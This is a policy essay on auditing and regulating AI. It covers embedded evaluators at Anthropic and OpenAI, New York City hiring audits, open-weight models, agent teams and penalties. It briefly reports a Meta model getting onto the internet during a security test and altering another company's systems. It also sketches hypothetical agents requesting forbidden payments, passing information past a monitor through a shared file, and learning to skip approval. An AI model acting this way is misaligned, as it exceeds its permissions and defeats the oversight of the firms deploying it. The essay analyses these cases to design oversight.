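The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the rule. Checking compliance with a limit on payments requires bank statements and records of approvals. Checking compliance with a duty to control the risks of unreleased models, such as the one California's SB 53 places on large developers, requires nearly everything on this list.

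### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

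Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Later terms removed this veto. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Their only source was Anthropic's internal report.

A larger METR assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, shows how deeper access can add detail to a company's public claims. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading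 indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR saw internal training figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. It neither asked for nor received access to the models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

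METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information. It said it was removing details that could help other developers speed up, which is plausible given that the subject was how to build better models faster. METR was free to report that the redactions had happened and how they affected its conclusions. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

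In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic might have preferred to avoid the second conclusion, so its publication is modest evidence that METR can reach its own view.

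SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, strong social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses the social ties, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Its role differs from that of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, who can order changes and usually keeps the findings confidential. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

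### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own subject to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise.

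Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training with tools that read models' internal states. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

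Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning text and many transcripts, though Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". They will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a group with influence over the company will see findings that the public won't.

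| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the autumn assessment, but Anthropic could decline requests | OpenAI and each assessor agree a scope; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, for some sensitive findings; for any non-public information in the November report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
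| Who can block or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What readers learn about the limits | METR can report redactions and their effect | Apollo and Transluce can report restrictions and their effect |

A short delay before publishing an audit's findings can protect the public. If an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer should repair it before criminals read about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. The delay should have a limit, because a finding about a model has little use once its successor has replaced it. METR published its acceleration assessment a week after the work ended, so although redaction kept evidence from readers, it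 caused little delay.

OpenAI's restrictions on talking to staff may matter more. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

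### New York City's hiring audits

All these arrangements are voluntary. New York City has had a compulsory audit since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though applicants might then sue under discrimination law.

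For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators took the position of job applicants and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test and don't have to tell anyone what they decide. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may use it but give the score less weight, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer that gets a poor audit result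 also has a reason to give the score slightly less weight on paper, because it then needn't publish anything.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the city's own checks were also weak. The responsible department received only two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the department.

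The city could fix much of this by making every large employer file a short statement that says whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, why not. Failing to file would be a breach, and a false statement would be evidence of a more serious one. Employers with nothing to audit would have some extra paperwork.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them from 2026.

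The Illinois duty should avoid New York City's main difficulty. It applies to developers above a compute and a revenue threshold, and these are few enough that the state can list them. If one of them has no audit in 2028, officials will know whom to ask. Here a trigger based on models and companies works better than one based on use, even though the auditor mostly examines the company's conduct.

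An audit can be only as demanding as the standard behind it. Large developers in Illinois have to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to test every new model for biological risks before staff use it. A promise to "keep risks at an acceptable level" gives the auditor almost nothing to check. A developer that expects an audit may therefore make fewer precise promises, unless the law or a regulator requires precision.

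Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to audit the most serious risks. Companies rarely make standard, verifiable claims, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have companies disclose their evidence so that researchers can use it to develop standards. METR's redacted report illustrates the problem, since outsiders can't improve a method if they can't see what it was applied to. But this objection is much weaker for security controls, incident reporting and internal access rules, which other industries already audit.

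Even a thorough audit would leave some harms out. Brundage and colleagues compare the Californian and New York laws with the risks they think audits should cover. They find that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Illinois's duties largely follow New York's.

### Who pays the auditor

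An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

The best evidence on a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random half of a group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

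Illinois or another state could copy the central fund by charging each large developer a levy and having a public body choose the auditor. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because a second assessment of a developer's security takes weeks and needs the same access as the first, while a second inspector can easily measure the smoke from a chimney again. The Gujarat regulator could also close a polluting factory, which gave factory owners a reason to care what the auditors wrote.

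Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States set up after Enron to inspect the auditors of public companies. That board exposes failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it has not eliminated them. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since the board picks many of the audits it reviews because they look risky.

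An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but it relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access and hopes to do a larger assessment in 2027. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Illinois's mandate at least prevents a large developer from skipping the next year's audit after an unwelcome one, though the developer could still hire a different auditor unless the rules limit its choice.

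### Too few auditors, and audits that change nothing

Frontier developers would like to hire most of the people who can audit them. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If ten developers each needed a team of six, that would be only 60 people, but six specialists in model behaviour can't also assess data-centre security, biological risks and company management. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, and that an accreditation programme certify them by level and speciality. Accreditation takes time to set up and, if it demands a long track record, would favour the handful of organisations that already have access. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more staff, and Accenture is already one of Anthropic's evaluators, but such firms often sell other services to the companies they would audit.

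More people would also be qualified to audit narrower claims. A general accountant with suitable software could check the invoice agents' payments, and a specialist in hiring statistics needs no access to a model's weights. A law that reserves the scarce experts for the few companies that only they can audit is more likely to produce good audits.

An audit can also make a company look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. The same could easily happen with AI. When METR agrees that the risk from certain models was low on a certain date, a hurried reader may take this as approval of the company. Auditors would reduce this misunderstanding by stating the assurance level on the front page, along with the evidence they asked for and didn't get. Transluce has promised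 to report its refused requests.

An audit report also has to reach someone who can act on it. New York City's law led to published ratios that nobody had to act on. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and expect insurers to offer audited companies better terms. Both would give developers a financial reason to fix the problems an audit finds, but mainly where a customer or insurer bears the loss. When the harm falls on outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police, a regulator or court has to apply the pressure.

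## Open weights, small models and new architectures

An accountant can audit a firm's payments without knowing what kind of model requested them, because the firm keeps records and controls the software around its agents. Supporters of conduct rules hope that one standard could cover large closed models, small downloaded ones and designs not yet invented. Such a standard is much harder to apply to someone who downloads a model, keeps no records and hides.

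### The same check for both invoice agents

Suppose the firm connects both agents to a test account at its bank and gives each the same 10,000 invoices, some of them fraudulent. The same monitor checks every payment request. The agent on the large closed model requests 4 payments that would break a limit. The small open-weight model is easier to fool, and its agent requests 60, but the monitor blocks all 64 payments.

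| What the auditor checks | Large closed model | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to unapproved suppliers | None on the bank statement | None on the bank statement |
| Payments above $5,000 without prior approval | None | None |
| Evidence that no data left the firm | Gateway log, plus the developer's contract or attestation | Gateway log |
| Forbidden requests the monitor blocked | 4 | 60 |

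Both agents pass, because the limits apply to payments, not requests. But with the small model, staff have to look into 60 blocked requests instead of 4, and the firm depends more on its monitor. If the monitor missed one forbidden request in 100, the firm could expect 0.04 bad payments per 10,000 invoices with the large model and 0.6 with the small one. A firm that chooses a cheaper model may therefore need a better monitor to meet the same standard.

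The check works because the firm's software holds the bank login, so a model can only request a payment. If the firm gave either model the login, that agent could bypass the monitor. Limits on what an agent writes are harder to enforce this way. To stop an agent from posing as a human witness, for example, the firm would need a second model to read every message. The firm could use a second model with either agent, but the closed model's developer may already run such a check on its servers.

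### Copies outside anyone's control

Suppose a fraudster downloads the same small model and uses it to write fake invoices. The fraud is still illegal, but there is no log, and an auditor wouldn't know whom to ask for one. Users can also remove the safeguards a developer has built into released weights.

A developer can do little about misuse of a model once people have downloaded it. When a customer uses a closed model, each request reaches the developer's servers from a known account, so the developer can look for misuse, close the account or repair the model. A downloaded model runs without any connection to the developer, who doesn't know who has copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it.

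A model is harder to withdraw once its weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer worldwide after the June export controls. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, describes GPT-4chan, an open model that its creator had trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere.

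A government can still regulate the services that a fraudster or attacker depends on. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban can apply to both. This works better for large models than for small ones, which people can run without rented servers and share privately.

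Harris also looks at what a criminal needs after the model has produced its answer. Someone spreading fake videos needs a social network, and someone making a biological weapon may need a supplier of synthetic DNA. If the law requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders, the screening works whether the customer used a textbook or any kind of model. A bank that checks whether an account belongs to the supplier named on an invoice can stop payment of a fake one, whether a model or a person wrote it. These are conduct rules for companies that the state can find. They help less against an attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers directly over the internet.

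### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. US officials were already worried about Chinese models, which were cheap and improving quickly. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the measures they considered, including limits on government purchases and official security warnings. The Commerce Department had also looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions against foreign developers that distilled American models.

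On 22 July, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and many others replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed it within days, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), but Anthropic did not.

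The signatories argue that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and free customers from relying on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can find and repair faults in an open model.

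The last argument relies on the history of open-source software, where anyone can read the code and correct a mistake. It applies only partly to models. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, but they can't find a fault by reading billions of numbers, and a repair doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the strongest model and keep it secret, in which case the question of open weights would be irrelevant. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all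 sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban whatever makes open models good. He sees distillation as learning from observed results, not theft. The letter's signatories also defend ordinary distillation, but they and Amodei agree that targeted laws should deal with unlawful extraction. The two sides were also closer on a ban than the publicity suggested. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and had released no open ones.

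By contrast, the voluntary framework that the White House previewed in August applied only to closed models that were among the most advanced and could threaten national security, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The government was therefore using openness to decide which models to review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) observed that this seemed to exempt the models that worried Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

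The threatened restrictions had not arrived by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported then that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). Lobbying continued in December, when *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) covered an appeal by the Business Software Alliance.

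### What a new release adds

Marginal risk is the added risk from releasing a model, compared with what people can already do using existing models, search engines and books. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, used marginal risk as its test in advising the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency reviewing open models. The NTIA also weighed marginal risk against the benefits. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains that the agency recommended no immediate restrictions, but wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

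*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that the best open model it tested trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months at cyberattacks. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it.

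AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. But AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. The estimate covers only cyber skills and doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A joint British and American test later found that Kimi K3 was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

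The lag between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open model matching it gives defenders time to prepare. If they need longer than the lag to protect themselves, they are exposed for the difference. A hospital that needs six months to repair its software would be exposed for two months if the lag were four months, and not at all if it were seven. This assumes that the closed model's safeguards work in the meantime and that the hospital starts repairs as soon as the closed model gains the ability.

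The same lag gives much less protection against biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. If P is 36 months, a seven-month lag leaves 29 months of exposure. The letter's argument that wide access helps defenders is therefore stronger for software than for biology. Amodei wants to settle such questions case by case by testing models before release.

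Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. At advertised prices, a full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model got less far on average, and the extra attempts help only if it sometimes succeeds.

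The first open model with a new dangerous ability may add a great deal of marginal risk, while a second, equally capable one adds very little. Stopping an American company from releasing the second model would deprive its users of some benefit and hardly hinder criminals.

The test can also approve a series of small increases in risk that are unacceptable in total. Suppose each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the release before. A regulator that allows any increase below two points would approve them all, and the attacker's chance would rise by ten points. To avoid this, the regulator could also compare the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, or with the risk if no open model had the ability.

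### Exemptions in Europe and California

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some of its duties. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 lifts these two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

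The exemption is easy to defend because a developer that has published its model has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. Responsibility for altered copies is harder to settle. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The firm would use far less than that to retrain its open-weight model on its own invoices, and so would most people who alter a model for harmful purposes, so the rules on deployers and users have to cover both.

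Harris opposes any exemption for open models. He looked for rules that open models specifically needed and found that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too. MacCarthy makes a similar case against the American framework, using two models from Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the tests the older one needed because its weights would be released.

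Tests of an open model should measure what it can do with its safeguards removed. If it lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, removing the safeguards gives a criminal little, although someone might still train it further. This responds to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use an altered version. MacCarthy's answer, that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, is true but weaker, because the developer of a closed model can notice and respond. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models before release, and to pay American developers that meet set standards of performance and safety.

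Testing also needs a consequence for models that fail, but American law can't stop a developer in China from publishing a model that failed. MacCarthy would allow only models that pass the tests to enter the US market, and would use that restriction as leverage in talks with China. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to work. Hedlin adds that if the United States proposes rules for open models but has no strong open models of its own, China may suspect it of trying to hold back Chinese industry.

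Open-source developers have had more success when they objected to particular duties. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires providers of operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this suits Windows but does not suit many versions of Linux, which volunteers maintain and which may have no central accounts. Legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856, which excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. The bill also clarifies that the duties do not apply to mere software components.

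These bills concern age checks, but similar objections arose over AI in 2024, when California's legislators amended SB 1047 so that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled. Slater concludes more generally that duties should depend on what someone knows and controls. AB 1856 follows this principle only roughly, because its test is based on the licence. A large company with millions of users might qualify if it used the right licence, even though it could easily ask their ages.

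### Neutral wording and unequal effects

A rule is neutral in its wording if it doesn't mention the kind of technology. It is neutral in its effect if equally careful people can comply at about the same cost whatever technology they use. Harris concedes that his rules, though the same for everyone, would be much easier for closed developers to meet.

| Duty on every developer | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
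|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Can do it | Can do it, but should also test likely modifications |
| Report serious incidents | Sees many on its own servers | Depends on what others tell it |
| Stop a user who breaks the law | Can close the account | Can't |
| Withdraw a faulty model | Can switch it off | Can only stop offering the download |

The last two duties could ban open weights even in a law that never mentions them. Whether that is a flaw depends on the reason for the unequal burden. A limit on smoke costs coal plants more than gas plants because coal makes more smoke, and that is the purpose of the limit. Likewise, if an open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic, the developer's inability to withdraw it is part of the danger, and the law should take that into account.

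The burden is harder to justify if both technologies are equally safe but the law accepts only one way of proving safety. Suppose a law on payment agents required the model's developer to monitor every request. The firm could not use its open-weight agent, even though the bank would block a forbidden payment from either agent. The law could avoid this by requiring the firm to prevent such payments and letting it choose how.

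Unequal effects can also favour open weights, as with a duty to prove which model handled an invoice.

New architectures raise the same problem. Many models write out their reasoning, and investigators now use that text, so a legislator might want to make developers keep it. But in 2024 researchers at Meta demonstrated a model that did part of its reasoning in internal numbers rather than words. A law requiring developers to record reasoning text would miss that part, and a law requiring readable reasoning would forbid the design. Forbidding it might be justified for a system whose conduct nobody could check in any other way, but the firm can compare payments with approvals without readable reasoning.

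### Small specialised models

The open letter's signatories expect companies to keep frontier models for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. In 2024, CDT quoted a Dell executive saying that customers were asking why they should pay for a very large model that contained little information about their business. If this continues, many decisions about loans, tenants and invoices will come from models far below any compute threshold. A conduct rule covers these models because it applies to the decisions they are used to make. A landlord's tool that rejects too many applicants from one group breaks the same law whether it has one billion parameters or a trillion.

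Specialised models are often easier to test, but they can be harder to find, because some run on a phone or laptop. A small model trained on biological data might be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation. A penalty after the harm would come too late, just as it would for a large model. A legislator who wants tests before release should therefore decide which models to test by whether they deal with a dangerous subject, as well as by size.

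### Teams of agents

Suppose the firm replaces its one invoice agent with a team, in which one agent reads invoices, another negotiates with suppliers and several make payments. Two of the paying agents each send Birch Freight $3,700 for the same $7,400 invoice. Each agent's log shows only a payment under the $5,000 limit, so a cap on the total for each invoice has to count payments by the whole team.

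Information can get past the monitor in the same way. The firm might bar an agent that has read a competitor's quote from writing to suppliers. In a team, one agent could read Harlow Paper's quote and put the price in a shared file, and the negotiating agent could use it without opening the quote. The monitor therefore has to track what the agents pass to one another, and treat an agent that opens the shared file as if it had read the quote.

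An auditor also needs a single record that lists all the agents' actions in order. If the agents' clocks differ by a minute, a payment may appear to come before its approval. The firm can prevent this by sending every payment and approval through one system that numbers them as they arrive. An approval should also come from an account that no agent can use, or one agent could approve another's payment.

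None of this depends on which models the team uses. The firm could mix open and closed models, as long as it remained responsible for their combined actions. If the agents belong to different firms, each firm may have only part of the record, and lawmakers would have to specify which records each must keep.

### Systems that keep learning

Most models keep the same weights after release until the developer updates them. A system that learns in use changes as it works, either by adjusting its weights or by saving notes that it reads later. Suppose an agent that processes invoices passes every test in January. Several suppliers then write "urgent, no approval needed" on their invoices, and staff approve the payments without checking them. The agent might learn to skip the approval request.

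Learning also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day for 90 days without a breach, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its breach rate at 1 in 30,000. If its weights change every night, each version has handled only 1,000 invoices, and the limit for the current version is 1 in 333. The firm can combine the days only if it has reason to think the updates did not affect the breach rate. It could get some evidence by running a fixed set of test invoices each night and returning to the previous version if the results got worse.

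To investigate a breach, the firm also has to know which version of the agent made the payment. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a year of nightly copies would fill almost 6 terabytes. By the end of the year, storing them would cost a little over $100 a month. An agent that learns through notes costs much less to record, since the firm can save each version of the notes the same way it saves the agent's instructions.

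The bank's block on unapproved payments works no matter how much the agent has learned. Where a limit depends on the model's own behaviour, the firm can turn off learning in its open-weight agent and keep the version it tested. It may have less choice with the closed model, because the developer decides when that model changes. Companies that build on closed models told CDT that frequent version changes made it harder to keep their products stable.

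## Enforcement after a breach

Records, tests and audits can show that an agent broke a limit, but a firm has little reason to care unless it faces consequences for the breach. Most firms will never be inspected, so whether they follow a conduct rule depends mainly on what they expect to happen if they break it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a firm can save money by leaving out a safeguard, and this will cause other people a loss of H. If the authorities catch the breach with probability p and the penalty is F, the firm expects to pay p × F, which equals the loss when F = H/p. The encyclopaedia article *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. A firm facing such a penalty will break the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

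Take a harm of $2 million and a firm worth $5 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed (H/p) | Can the firm pay it? | What the firm expects to pay for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | No | $500,000 |
| 40% | $5 million | Only just | $2 million |
| 50% | $4 million | Yes | $2 million |

The firm has a 10% chance of being caught and only $5 million to lose, so its expected loss is at most $500,000, and it won't buy a safeguard that costs more than that. If the safeguard costs $800,000, the firm leaves it out and other people lose $2 million. If audits raise the chance of detection to 50%, the firm buys the safeguard, even with the penalty set at a fifth of its original size.

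Auditability and penalties are therefore partly interchangeable, because the firm responds to the expected fine, p multiplied by F. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for the highest possible fine and less detection, since inspectors cost money and a fine only transfers it. This doesn't work on a firm that can't pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that people see very high fines for minor acts as unfair. Better detection, unlike a larger fine, also lets somebody stop the agent before it makes many more bad payments.

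Good records also reduce mistakes. Suppose the authorities wrongly clear 20% of the guilty firms they investigate and wrongly penalise 10% of the innocent ones. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, deterrence falls by 30%, because both errors reduce how much a firm can expect to save in penalties by obeying the rule. At 50% detection, the penalty would have to rise from $4 million to about $5.7 million to restore deterrence, and the firm is worth less than that.

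The penalty for a missing log matters too. If the penalty is $4 million for a forbidden payment and $100,000 for a lost log, a firm that finds a breach in its own records saves money by losing them. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar problem, in which offenders hide their assets to avoid a fine. They conclude that the fine for lying should generally be higher than the fine for the original offence.

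### Lawsuits or rules in advance

An injured person can also make a firm pay by suing it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares this kind of liability with safety regulation. The choice between them depends on four factors: whether the regulator or the private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

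The factors lead to different answers when an invoice agent sends a stranger $40,000 owed to Birch Freight than when an attacker uses a model's help to kill thousands of people.

| Factor | Invoice error | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The firm knows its suppliers and software better than any agency | Developers know their own models, but a government may know more about attackers and can compare developers |
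| Who can pay | The firm | Probably no company |
| Who can escape suit | Hardly anyone, since Birch Freight knows who owes it money | The attacker may be dead or hidden, and victims may be unable to prove what the model contributed |
| What each system costs to run | Lawsuits cost money only after an error, but inspections of every firm cost money every year | Supervising a few developers costs little compared with the harm |

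Liability suits the invoice error on every count. For the attack, the inability to pay and the difficulty of suing both favour regulation. Knowledge is a weaker argument for regulation, since an agency that doesn't understand a model may demand the wrong precautions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone.

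Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability rather than regulation for frontier AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would use tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability acts directly on the central problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also argues for more attention to remedies after harm, because AI systems that adapt and depend on their context are hard to assess beforehand. The paper points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a sign that legislators recognise how hard it is for victims to get evidence. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective.

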